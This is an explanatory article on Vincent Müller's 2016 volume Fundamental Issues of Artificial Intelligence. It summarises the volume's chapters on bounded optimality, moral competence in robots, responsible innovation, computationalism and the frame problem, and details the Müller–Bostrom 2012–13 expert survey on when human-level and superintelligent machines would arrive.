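# Müller's Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence (2016) and its survey of expert opinion

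## What is this book, where did it come from, and how should it be cited?

*Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a collection of 33 papers on the philosophy and theory of artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Vincent C. Müller edited it, and Springer published it in the Synthese Library, a series on epistemology, logic and the philosophy of science. Most of the papers ask what computation, information and cognition are, and what a machine would need in order to be intelligent. The book is known in debates about AI risk for its last chapter, in which Müller and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom report their poll asking AI researchers and theorists when machines would be able to do most human jobs and how that would turn out for humanity.

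The book came out of the second meeting of "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" (PT-AI), a conference series that Müller runs. The first meeting was in Thessaloniki in 2011, and the sixth was in Amsterdam in October 2025. Müller held a post at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki from 1998 to 2019 and a research fellowship at Oxford from 2011 to 2015. He is now a professor at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, according to *2025 Covey Award Winner* (2025), a notice from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP).

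### The Oxford conference and the choice of papers

That meeting took place at St Antony's College, Oxford, on 21 and 22 September 2013. PT-AI invited work on the necessary and sufficient conditions for artificial intelligence, on how these relate to intelligence in humans and other natural agents, and on the ethical and social problems AI raises or will raise. The call suggested 21 topics, including superintelligence. The eight invited speakers included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Luciano Floridi and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan. Of the eight, only Russell, the roboticist Jean-Christophe Baillie and the logician Selmer Bringsjord have chapters in the book. Dennett's lecture is available in the conference videos.

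Müller explains the selection in a one-page editorial note. He received 103 extended abstracts by the deadline, and at least two referees reviewed each one double-blind. He accepted 34 (33%) for presentation. In a second round, the contributors, including invited speakers and some authors whom Müller had invited separately, openly reviewed and discussed one another's full papers. Nine more papers did not get through this round. Springer then ran its own review, which led to further revisions. Müller's final count is 27 submitted papers, 3 from invited speakers and 3 from additional invited authors.

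These figures can be checked against PT-AI's *Programme* (2013), which lists 34 contributed talks, 26 of which became chapters. Three more chapters come from keynote speakers. The chapters by Gualtiero Piccinini, Nicholas Shea and Klaus Mainzer don't match any talk on the programme, so they are presumably the three additional invited papers. That makes 32 chapters, and the remaining one is Müller's own introduction, which he seems to have counted among the 27 "submitted" ones.

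The survey was one of the 34 ordinary talks. Müller presented it at noon on the Sunday, in a half-hour slot, under the title "A Poll Among Experts". The chapter therefore went through review, but Müller was its co-author, the conference organiser and the book's editor, and fellow contributors did much of the second-round reviewing. This is normal for a conference volume, but it is a lighter review than the chapter's later standing might suggest.

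The process was also slow. The organisers had planned to publish early in 2014. In his editorial note, signed in June 2015, Müller admitted that the work "took much longer than anticipated". The hardcover came out on 15 June 2016, when the answers to the poll were at least three years old.

### What the 33 chapters are about

The book has an introduction and five parts. "Computing" (six chapters) opens with Russell on what rationality can mean for a machine with limited computing power. Other contributors ask whether the same computation can run on physically different hardware, and whether computation has any place in enactivism, the view that cognition consists in an organism's active interaction with its surroundings.

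One of the four chapters in "Information" returns to John Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment in which a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding Chinese. In another, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic tries to bring information, computation and cognition under one framework, starting from the idea that information is a difference in one physical system that makes a difference in another.

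"Cognition and Reasoning" is by far the largest part, with twelve chapters. Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu write about Leibniz and Watson, IBM's question-answering system. Piccinini examines the theory that cognition is computation and whether it can be tested empirically. Madeleine Ransom argues that emotions do not solve the frame problem, roughly the problem of how a reasoner can tell what is relevant without checking everything it knows.

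The six chapters of "Embodied Cognition" are about the role of the body and the environment in intelligence. Baillie writes from the standpoint of developmental robotics, in which engineers try to build robots that learn somewhat as children do. Massimiliano Cappuccio finds early elements of the embodied approach in the writings of Alan Turing, who is usually remembered as a father of the symbolic approach.

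"Ethics" has four chapters, which were the four papers in one Sunday session of the conference, called "Morals". Matthias Scheutz argues for building moral competence into autonomous machines, Marcello Guarini and Jordan Benko study how the order in which people meet moral cases affects their judgments, Miles Brundage applies ideas about responsible innovation to AI, and the survey comes last. The part runs from page 517 to page 572, about a tenth of the book, according to the page numbers in *2nd PT-AI 2013*, an entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp. Perhaps three of the book's 33 chapters are about risk in some sense, and only the survey makes superintelligence its main subject.

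Sarosiek (2017), *Jeszcze raz o ucieleśnionej sztucznej inteligencji* ("Once more on embodied artificial intelligence"), is an early ten-page review of the book in a Polish philosophy journal. It discusses eleven chapters, none of them from the ethics part. It gives the ethical chapters one sentence of praise and does not mention the poll. Sarosiek took the book's lesson to be that intelligence needs a body and that algorithms alone cannot explain it, and she held that the contributors agreed on this. That overstates their agreement, since her own summary includes a chapter by Marcin Miłkowski that, as she notes, does not deal with embodied systems. Still, she was closer to the book's main focus than someone who knows it only through the survey.

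### Müller's introduction

In the four-page first chapter, *New developments in the philosophy of AI*, Müller (2016) reflects on a remark Dennett posted on Twitter two days before the conference: "It's getting interesting again." Müller finds two reasons for the "again", one related to cognitive science and the other to ethics.

Müller writes that AI and cognitive science used to be a marriage, with philosophy as best man. Until the 1980s, most people in what the philosopher John Haugeland called "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI) accepted a division of labour. Cognitive scientists would find out how humans and other natural systems think, and AI engineers would test their hypotheses by building them into machines and use whatever worked. This arrangement rested on machine functionalism, a philosophical thesis that Müller traces to Hilary Putnam's work of 1960. On this view, all thinking creatures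 share a certain abstract function that takes sensory input and the creature's present state, and yields behaviour and a new state. If thinking is the computation of such a function, and the computation works on symbols that stand for things in the world, then it does not matter whether neurons or transistors carry it out, so a scientist can discover the program in a brain and an engineer can write it again for a computer.

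Another usual assumption was that cognition is a kind of central control. The agent senses its surroundings, builds a model, makes a plan and acts, typically choosing the action that scores best by some measure of utility. Müller says that every part of this picture has met powerful criticism. He does not go through the criticisms, which many of the later chapters discuss.

AI and cognitive science then diverged. Cognitive scientists stopped assuming that thought must be the processing of symbols by algorithm. They took up theories that explain thought largely through the body or the changing dynamics of a system, and Müller thinks their field was becoming another name for cognitive psychology. AI did well without them. Müller credits faster computers, larger data sets, steady improvement of algorithms and a preference for narrow, feasible problems. He adds that the success "does not seem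 to be due to massive new deep insight". The preprint of the introduction, dated February 2015, does not mention neural networks.

Before 2015, Müller had already said that the old consensus was under threat, in the blurb for *The Philosophy & Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, the volume from the Thessaloniki conference. The blurb also laid out ways to respond, such as replacing classical cognitive science with an embodied theory or looking for a fresh start in neuroscience. The 2016 introduction adds the second reason, the long-term risk of AI.

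Here Müller separates "small" from "big" ethics. Small ethics concerns effects on a relatively small scale. His examples are surveillance, jobs, weapons, care, and the effect of AI and robots on how humans see themselves. "Small" refers only to scale, and some of these issues may require policy intervention. Big ethics concerns a very large impact on society and humankind as a whole. Russell had posed this as the question "what if we succeed?", and Müller notes that academics had only recently begun to discuss it. He cites the survey as a reason to start now, because experts gave better-than-even odds of human-level machines by mid-century. He also presents the survey's average probability of a bad outcome as the share of experts who expect one.

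The introduction ends with Müller's prediction that the debate about risk will force philosophers back to the classical themes, among them the relation between AI and cognitive science. He makes this prediction in one sentence, without explaining it. Presumably he thinks that whether machines will overtake humans depends on what machines can do at all, which is hard to judge without a view on whether intelligence is computation, whether it needs a body, and whether it is one thing that can increase without limit. If intelligence needs a body, for instance, a forecast based on the growth of computing power leaves out something essential. This would also explain how a book with so little about risk in it could still be presented as important to the subject.

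The survey is evidence against part of this argument. Müller and Bostrom deliberately avoided the classical questions by defining their target as what a machine can do in human professions, so that respondents with very different theories of intelligence could all answer. Forecasters can evidently do much of their work with such a definition. Müller also leaves the ethics of AI to a separate entry in a later handbook chapter, *Philosophy of AI*, which gives little reason to think the two discussions have merged. The prediction looks better for anyone who wants to know whether a forecast is *right*, because they have to examine the reasons behind it, and those soon lead to the classical questions.

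### Citing the book and the survey

The book's correct reference is:

> Müller, Vincent C. (ed.) (2016). *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*. Synthese Library, vol. 376. Cham: Springer.

And for the survey:

> Müller, Vincent C., and Nick Bostrom (2016). "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion". Chapter 33 (pp. 555–572) in *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Vincent C. Müller. Synthese Library, vol. 376. Cham: Springer.

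The hardcover's ISBN is 978-3-319-26483-7. The introduction occupies pages 1–4.

Conflicting publication details for Müller's *Fundamental issues of artificial intelligence* circulate widely, and most date from before printing. The uncorrected proofs, the conference website and the PhilArchive entry all give the volume number as 377. The PhilArchive entry also lists Berlin as the place of publication and the length as 570 pages. Springer's record lists volume 376, Cham and 572 pages.

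The page numbers differ because one chapter runs longer in print than in the proofs. The two versions agree up to the eighth chapter, Yoshihiro Maruyama's on the Chinese Room. In print, that chapter runs on to page 127, where the ninth was due to begin. The ninth therefore starts on page 129, and every later chapter also starts two pages later than in the proofs. This moves the start of the survey from page 553 to page 555. The free preprint of the survey, which many people read instead of the book, still has 553–571 in its heading, so only the printed page numbers are safe to cite for quotations.

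Müller and Bostrom (2014) also published a short summary of the results, *Future progress in artificial intelligence: A poll among experts*, in *AI Matters* (volume 1, issue 1, pages 9–11). It has the same subtitle as the Oxford talk. The 2014 and 2016 publications report the same poll, so a review that counts them as two surveys counts the same respondents twice.

Dates cause the most trouble. The bibliography site researchr dates Müller and Bostrom's chapter to 2013, the year of the conference, and Sarosiek misdates the conference to 2015. In August 2025 Müller uploaded the old preprint to arXiv, where AI researchers post new papers, so a search can return it with a 2025 date. The heading of Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, still has the right year, but a reference manager may not pick that up. Müller and Bostrom sent out the first questionnaires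 in November 2012 and drew up their last list of respondents in May 2013. These dates matter because the survey is a forecast. The overall median year for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040, about 27 years after the respondents answered, but a reader who thinks the poll was taken in 2025 would read that as a forecast of 15 years.

The correct year for the reference is 2016, but anyone using the poll as a point in a time series should date it 2012–13, when it was conducted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, draws a trend from a series of expert surveys that begins with "Müller and Bostrom (2016)", followed by "Grace et al. (2018)". The publication dates are two years apart, but Grace and her colleagues questioned their respondents in 2016, at least three years after the poll.

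## What do the chapters on rationality, cognition and ethics argue?

In the first chapter after Müller's introduction, *Rationality and Intelligence: A Brief Update*, Russell seeks a definition of intelligence precise enough for researchers to build on one another's results. The chapter updates his 1997 paper and considers four candidates: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality, which he prefers. The formal version of bounded optimality comes from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), which he wrote with Devika Subramanian, a computer scientist then at Cornell.

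### Perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent may know very little, but it must make the best use of what it knows instantly, and finding the best action takes computation. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a tournament chess program could in principle search every line of play to the end and choose the best move, but it would lose on time long before it finished. No program on a real machine can be perfectly rational except in trivial environments, though perfect rationality is still useful as an upper limit.

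Calculative rationality removes the time limit. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate, so it would be perfectly rational on an infinitely fast computer. Such programs exist, and much of early AI research aimed to build them, but they can take far too long to run. Russell and Subramanian's calculatively rational chess program may need 10^50 times longer than it has. Researchers usually responded by designing the ideal program first and then speeding it up with shortcuts. Russell and Subramanian suspected this was a poor place to start, though they admitted they couldn't prove it.

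The statistician I. J. Good proposed metalevel rationality in 1971. An agent that is rational in this sense maximises expected utility, taking into account the time and computation it spends deliberating. One part of the agent thinks about the world, and a second part, the metalevel, decides which of those thoughts are worth having. A chess program of this kind would examine only the positions most likely to change its choice of move. But the metalevel's own computations also take time, and finding the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original decision. Adding another level to supervise the metalevel creates the same problem at that level. Rough approximations do work, and in a 2017 talk, *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recalls getting very good results when he used one to control search in games. However, an approximation doesn't meet the definition, which requires the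 best deliberation for each individual decision.

### Bounded optimality

Russell's way out is to stop evaluating actions or deliberations and evaluate programs, since a program is what a designer actually chooses. Take a machine M, a set of environments E with a probability for each, and a utility function U that scores the whole history of an environment. When a program l runs on M, it produces a certain behaviour, Agent(l, M), which fixes what the agent does after every possible sequence of perceptions. That includes doing nothing while it is still computing. The behaviour leads to some history in each environment, U scores the history, and the average of these scores is the program's value, V. The bounded-optimal program is then:

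> lₒₚₜ = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), over all programs l that M can run

"Argmax" means the l that makes V largest. Perfect rationality also maximises V, but over every conceivable behaviour, including those that no program on M could produce. Bounded optimality is always attainable, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them must do as well as any other. For a computer with eight megabytes of memory, there are 2 to the power of about 67 million possible programs.

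An invented example shows how this changes the verdict on a program. A computer has to choose which ambulance to send. Utility is 1 if it names the ambulance that would arrive first, and 0 if it names another or misses the deadline. An exact program compares every route, takes 40 seconds and is always right. A quick program compares straight-line distances, takes 2 seconds and is right 85% of the time. The machine can also run the quick program and then the exact one, and act on the better answer it has when time is up. The expected utilities are:

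| Program | Deadline at 10 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.20 |
| Quick | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Quick, then exact | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The exact program is calculatively rational but useless with a ten-second deadline. On a machine five times as fast, it would finish in 8 seconds and outperform the quick program, so which program is bounded-optimal depends on the hardware.

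Russell and Subramanian prove the general results behind both columns. With a known deadline, the best single procedure that finishes in time is enough. With an uncertain deadline, a sequence of increasingly good procedures can do better, and Russell and Subramanian give algorithms for finding the best sequence. They tried this on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. At the best letter rate, about six a minute, the optimal sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

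These are very simple agents, and the strict definition is awkward for anything larger, because a small change to the machine can change which program is optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define *asymptotic* bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in running time, as the theory of algorithms does. A program l qualifies if there are constants k and n₀ such that, in every class of environments with complexity n above n₀, l on a machine k times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. In the ambulance example, if the exact program's running time doubled with every junction added to the map, no fixed speed-up would be enough for all cities, so the program would not qualify.

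The looser definition allows a result about unknown deadlines. A machine can run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If each program is strictly optimal for its own deadline, a machine four times as fast can match a program designed for the actual deadline. Rounding the deadline up to the next doubling requires at most twice the speed, and running the shorter programs first requires at most another doubling.

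Bounded optimality differs from the better-known idea of bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that the economist Herbert Simon introduced the latter in the 1950s to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics. Simon mostly studied agents that "satisfice", meaning they choose the first option that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian thought this described real decision-makers well but gave designers no general standard for what counts as good enough.

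### What the 2016 version adds

Russell keeps his 1997 definition, and the newer work he cites is mostly about how a machine might get closer to meeting it. Some of this is his own research, with Nick Hay and others, on how to choose which computation to run next. Many game programs evaluate a move by simulating games that follow from it, and a popular method chooses the next simulation much as a gambler chooses among slot machines. The two problems call for different rules, because a gambler wants every pull to pay, while a bad simulation wastes only time and what matters is the move the program finally makes. Russell also cites work on hierarchical planning, in which an agent reasons about large steps, such as getting to the airport, before it works out the small ones, and on "program equilibrium", which applies the same idea of choosing programs instead of actions to the players in game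 theory.

The chapter cites no work on deep learning, but the definition fits it rather well. Training a neural network of fixed size is a search among programs that a given machine can run, which is closer to bounded optimality than to speeding up an ideal reasoner. Russell and Subramanian had expected that the best designs would be "rather arcane" and that learning would play a large part in finding them.

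In *Humans*, the cognitive scientist Griffiths links the idea closely to his own "resource rationality", a model of how people should think given limited mental resources. On this view, some apparent human errors are what a good program produces on limited hardware. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models working on several problems with a shared budget, where they have to decide whether more computation is worthwhile. Its results suggest that knowing when to stop working on a problem is a separate skill from solving it. Five of the six flagship models covered more than half of the problems, but only one had a rate above 50% for changing strategy in a resource-rational way.

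### Where the utility function comes from

The whole definition depends on U, which it takes as given. Russell and Subramanian call U "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. If the designer writes down the wrong U, the bounded-optimal program is the one that best achieves the wrong objective.

Russell has since made this his main concern. In the 2017 talk he says that by 1994 he already saw a problem of control but didn't understand exactly why control would fail. His later answer is that the danger comes from very competent machines with badly specified objectives. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls building machines to optimise a fixed, known objective the "standard model" of AI, and argues that outside the laboratory people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. He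 proposes that a machine should be uncertain about the true objective. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), the principles behind this are that the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, that it begins unsure what they are, and that it learns about them from human behaviour.

This later view doesn't refute the chapter. If U stands for what people really want, a program that asks for guidance could well be the bounded-optimal one, because it avoids serious mistakes about U. But the hard part is then dealing with uncertainty about U rather than finding the best program for a given U, and the chapter offers little help with that.

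### Scheutz on moral competence

In *The Need for Moral Competency in Autonomous Agent Architectures*, Matthias Scheutz, who builds robots and cognitive architectures, argues that engineers must build moral abilities deep into the system that controls a robot. He reasons that robots in homes, hospitals and war will have to make some decisions on their own, and that any ordinary decision can turn into a moral one.

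For a household robot that only fetches things, bringing someone their car keys is routine unless that person is drunk. A designer could add a rule for that case, but no list of such rules would cover everything people ask for, so the robot needs a general ability to notice when a request raises a moral question.

How much Scheutz demands depends on what moral competence is. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divides it into four parts: a system of norms with the language to discuss them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), Scheutz wrote that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary competence of this kind. Language models can now discuss norms and give reasons for a choice at length, so that statement is now dated, though a system that talks well about a norm may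 not act on it.

The same premises can support the opposite policy. If any task can become a moral one and nobody knows how to make a machine morally competent, it is safer to give robots less autonomy and leave hard cases to people. A robot that acts on its own moral judgment can also make mistakes that a simpler machine, which stops and calls for help, cannot. Scheutz's best reply is that help won't always come in time, and that choosing to do nothing can also harm people. This is convincing for a care robot alone with a patient in an emergency, but much less so for the many robots that could safely stop and wait.

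### Brundage on responsible innovation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation*, Miles Brundage criticizes work on AI's social effects for two reasons. It concentrates on particular applications, which leaves researchers in other areas with little guidance, and it is done in one-off studies instead of being part of how researchers work. He sees a better model in "responsible innovation", an approach in which scientists consider the social side of their research as they do it. The approach had previously dealt mainly with fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geoengineering.

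Brundage concludes from it that researchers have a duty to consider the social consequences of their design choices, to reflect on why they work on one problem or application rather than another, and to ask the public what it wants from AI and needs to know about it. Someone developing software that tracks people on video, for instance, would think about whether the system has to store faces, whether to develop it for care homes or for police surveillance, and what the people on camera would accept.

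All this relies on researchers who are willing and free to act on their conclusions. A company can give the surveillance project to someone else, and a competitor can build it anyway. BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a British study, includes "Good intentions are not enough" among its lessons from the first waves of responsible AI. Brundage later tried out methods from this tradition for his dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and concluded that they had "substantial potential" for AI but still needed a sounder footing. His three duties seem a reasonable description of good professional conduct, but they cannot replace rules that also bind people who ignore the duties.

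### Piccinini on whether cognition is computation

Russell could define intelligence without deciding how brains work, which is the question that interests Gualtiero Piccinini. In his chapter, *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, he objects that scientists and philosophers often assume without argument that inner computations explain our cognitive abilities. He wants to make this theory testable. In a blog post of the same title, he traces it to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 connected a kind of digital neural network to Turing's theory of computation.

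Piccinini argues that this requires a fact about which computations a system performs, and that the theory must not be true by definition. If every physical process counted as computation, for example, the brain would compute, but so would a rock. He therefore treats a computer as a mechanism that processes its inputs by a rule that does not depend on what they are physically made of. A computation does not have to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a mousetrap can be made of wood or plastic but has to catch a mouse.

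Piccinini then turns to neuroscience. Neurons communicate in spike trains, which are sequences of brief electrical pulses, and he concludes that the processing of these trains by populations of neurons explains cognition. He counts this processing as computation, but neither digital nor analog. A spike either happens or doesn't, whereas the signal in an analog computer varies smoothly. But spikes matter mainly for their rate and timing, and they don't form the strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet that digital computation requires.

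If he is right, part of the old alliance between AI and cognitive science that Müller describes survives, because cognition is still computation and computation can still run on different materials. But engineers could no longer assume that the brain runs the sort of program they write. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, defend the theory but list what it must still account for, including consciousness and the tractability of cognition. Tractability is close to Russell's problem, because a theory of thought has to describe computations that a brain could finish in time.

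### Ransom on emotions and the frame problem

The frame problem began in logic-based AI. When an agent acts, most things stay as they were, but a program that reasons by logic can't infer this unless someone states it. In Seager's example, the program needs a separate statement that dialling a phone number doesn't change the number. Such statements multiply quickly. Logicians have since solved this version of the problem by formalising the rule that things stay the same unless something acts on them.

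Philosophers saw a wider problem behind the frame problem, which is how to tell what is relevant. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, divides this wider problem in two. The intracontext problem is to pick out the relevant actions and consequences once the agent knows what sort of situation it is in. The intercontext problem is to recognise the situation in the first place. For example, the lack of milk in the fridge matters to a shopper in a supermarket, but it stops mattering if an earthquake starts.

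Several authors have suggested that emotions help people manage this. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that past experience attaches good or bad feelings, which he called somatic markers, to options, and that these feelings let us discard most options quickly. Ransom accepts that such feelings can help with the intracontext problem, as one rule of thumb among several. They can't solve it alone, because Damasio's patients with damage to the brain region involved could still find reasonable solutions to social and moral problems in the laboratory, even though they made terrible decisions about their own lives.

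Ransom's main argument is about the intercontext problem. What we feel about a thing usually depends on the context. A knife is welcome when we are cooking but frightening in an attacker's hand. Darwin noted that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, though neither is disgusting on its own. We must already have recognised the situation to have the right feeling, so the feeling can't be how we recognise it. Ransom considers a possible counterexample, a rabbit that flees from a hawk whatever else it was doing. She replies that few things are so consistently bad for humans, and that a reflex is not the flexible intelligence that needs explaining.

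The argument against emotions is persuasive, but it also makes Scheutz's task look harder, because a robot has to recognise that a request for car keys has become a moral matter before it can apply its moral rules. Ransom's wider claim now looks less convincing. She wrote that attempts to build generally intelligent machines had failed largely because of the intercontext problem, and she doubted that anyone could write enough rules to solve it. Language models can now often identify the kind of situation a few lines of text describe, although nobody wrote them rules of relevance. They learned from examples, an approach her chapter does not consider.

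## How was the expert survey done, and what did it find?

By 2012, some people worried that superintelligence would arrive within decades, while others dismissed the idea as science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed. They wrote a short online questionnaire, dated September 2012, and invited four groups to answer it.

### Who answered

| Group | Members | Invited | Responses | Rate |
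|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | People who attended the Thessaloniki conference in 2011 | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| AGI | People who attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% |
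| All | | | 170 of 549 | 31% |

Most of those invited received an email with a personal link and up to two reminders at ten-day intervals. Müller and Bostrom couldn't get individual addresses for members of the Greek association, so they wrote to its mailing list. For the TOP100 group, they used the citation ranking in Microsoft Academic Search and replaced any authors who had died to keep the total at 100.

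The PT-AI group consisted mostly of theorists, many of them critical of claims that AI would make easy progress. Most of the AGI group did technical work, and they believed that the field should return to its original goal of general intelligence. The Greek group were published AI researchers, and the TOP100 group were mainly senior technical people, many of them in the United States. The PT-AI and AGI groups had been to conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and Müller and Bostrom say this explains those groups' higher response rates.

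The 170 responses came from slightly fewer than 170 people, because Müller and Bostrom sent one invitation to anyone who belonged to two groups but counted the response in both. Computer scientists gave 107 of the responses, philosophers 20, and psychologists and cognitive scientists 14. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their technical expertise in AI at 6.26 on average and their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85.

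### What counted as high-level machine intelligence

Müller and Bostrom thought "human-level intelligence" was hard to define and would put some respondents off, and that terms such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would link the questionnaire to a particular camp. They therefore asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They call the term newly coined, but Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) had already used the abbreviation for "human-level machine intelligence".

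Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most" professions. The phrase could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could do hundreds of rare specialist jobs but couldn't drive, clean or serve in a shop might meet the first definition but not the second.

Respondents pointed out other gaps in their comments, which the PT-AI conference series published as *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify. If so, the target might already have been reached, depending on how finely one divides the professions. The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop could imagine separate machines matching people in separate, tightly specified jobs, but not one machine doing most jobs at once, and he felt that the wording forced him to answer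 "never". Caspar Bowden asked whether HLMI needed a body, since software could be an accountant but not a tennis player.

The definition also leaves out cost. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) suggested a stricter version, which requires a machine to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the official US list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. Changing any of these numbers could move the forecast by years, and each respondent in 2012–13 had to choose their own values.

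### Earlier polls

Müller and Bostrom list four earlier polls and tried to make their own questions comparable. The computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues in 1972. According to Muehlhauser (2016), 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. (Müller and Bostrom print lower percentages, but theirs add up to only 62 and look like head-counts.) At AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never". Many voters were probably students, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, polled 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The median year they gave for an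 even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it has to converse like a human, was 2040. Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people in 2011, and the median year for an even chance of a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom warn at the outset that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked. Their own overall median of 2040 is close to that. Michie's poll is an exception, because its median answer was fifty years, as Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism*.

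### Which approaches looked promising

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI". Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before estimating when it would arrive.

Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Algorithms taken from neuroscience got 42.0%, as did integrated cognitive architectures, which combine abilities such as memory and planning in one system. Artificial neural networks followed with 39.6%, faster hardware with 37.3% and large datasets with 35.5%. Logic-based systems, once the core of the field, got 21.3%, and robotics only 4.1%.

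Modern language models came from combining the options ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. The respondents had more faith in AI's partnership with cognitive science, which Müller describes in his introduction as having ended. They weren't far wrong about neural networks, though, and many may have had a combination in mind, since they could choose several options.

The groups gave similar answers except on whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular brain into software. In the AGI group 46% selected it, compared with nobody in the TOP100 group. Müller and Bostrom also checked whether the approaches people favoured were linked to the dates they gave, for example whether believers in embodied systems expected a longer wait, and found no links worth reporting.

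The survey doesn't give a clear count of the sceptics. About 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven answered "never" when asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of achieving it. So at least twenty people either skipped the question about the year or gave one despite ruling out every method. Perhaps some of them ticked the option to express doubt about the whole idea.

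### When HLMI would arrive

The main question was a fixed-probabilities question, meaning that it named probabilities and asked for years. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". They then read: "By what year would you see" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability "for such HLMI to exist?" For each probability they could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". The median answers were:

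| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The four groups gave similar years for a 10% chance of HLMI but differed much more on the year for a 90% chance. The Greek group gave both the earliest year for 10% and the latest for 90%. The theorists of the PT-AI group, who might be expected to be the most sceptical, gave almost the same year for a 50% chance as the most-cited researchers. The overall median for a 50% chance, 2040, is also the median of the AGI group, the largest of the four. The medians of the other three groups are eight to ten years later.

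Individual respondents disagreed much more than these medians suggest. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu, for instance, wrote in the PT-AI comments that he expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025. The standard deviation of the 50% answers, which measures their spread, was 153 years.

The overall mean year for an even chance was 2081, four decades later than the median, because respondents could choose years centuries away but none before 2012. In a group of 170, one person answering 5000 instead of 2040 raises the mean by about 17 years and hardly affects the median, so the median is the better guide to a typical answer.

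Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the averages, since they give no year. Two people (1.2%) chose "never" for the 10% probability, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Leaving them out makes little difference at 50%, but at 90% it removes one respondent in six, all of them from the sceptical end. A median can include these answers, because "never" is later than any date. If Müller and Bostrom left them out of the medians too, the 90% median of 2075 is earlier than the true midpoint of opinion.

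### From HLMI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom next asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the probability that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years and within 30 years of that. The questionnaire had "any human", which their text changes to "every human". They call this superintelligence, although their definition, taken from Bostrom's book, requires a machine to be far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest, not just in most professions.

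The overall median estimate was 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Most respondents therefore doubted that a machine would go from ordinary human ability to far beyond it almost at once, but thought it would probably do so within thirty years. The groups differed widely on the longer period. The median was 90% in the AGI group, 60% in the PT-AI group, 55% in the Greek group and 50% in the TOP100 group of most-cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That describes the AGI group's view well, but the TOP100 group thought it only as likely as not.

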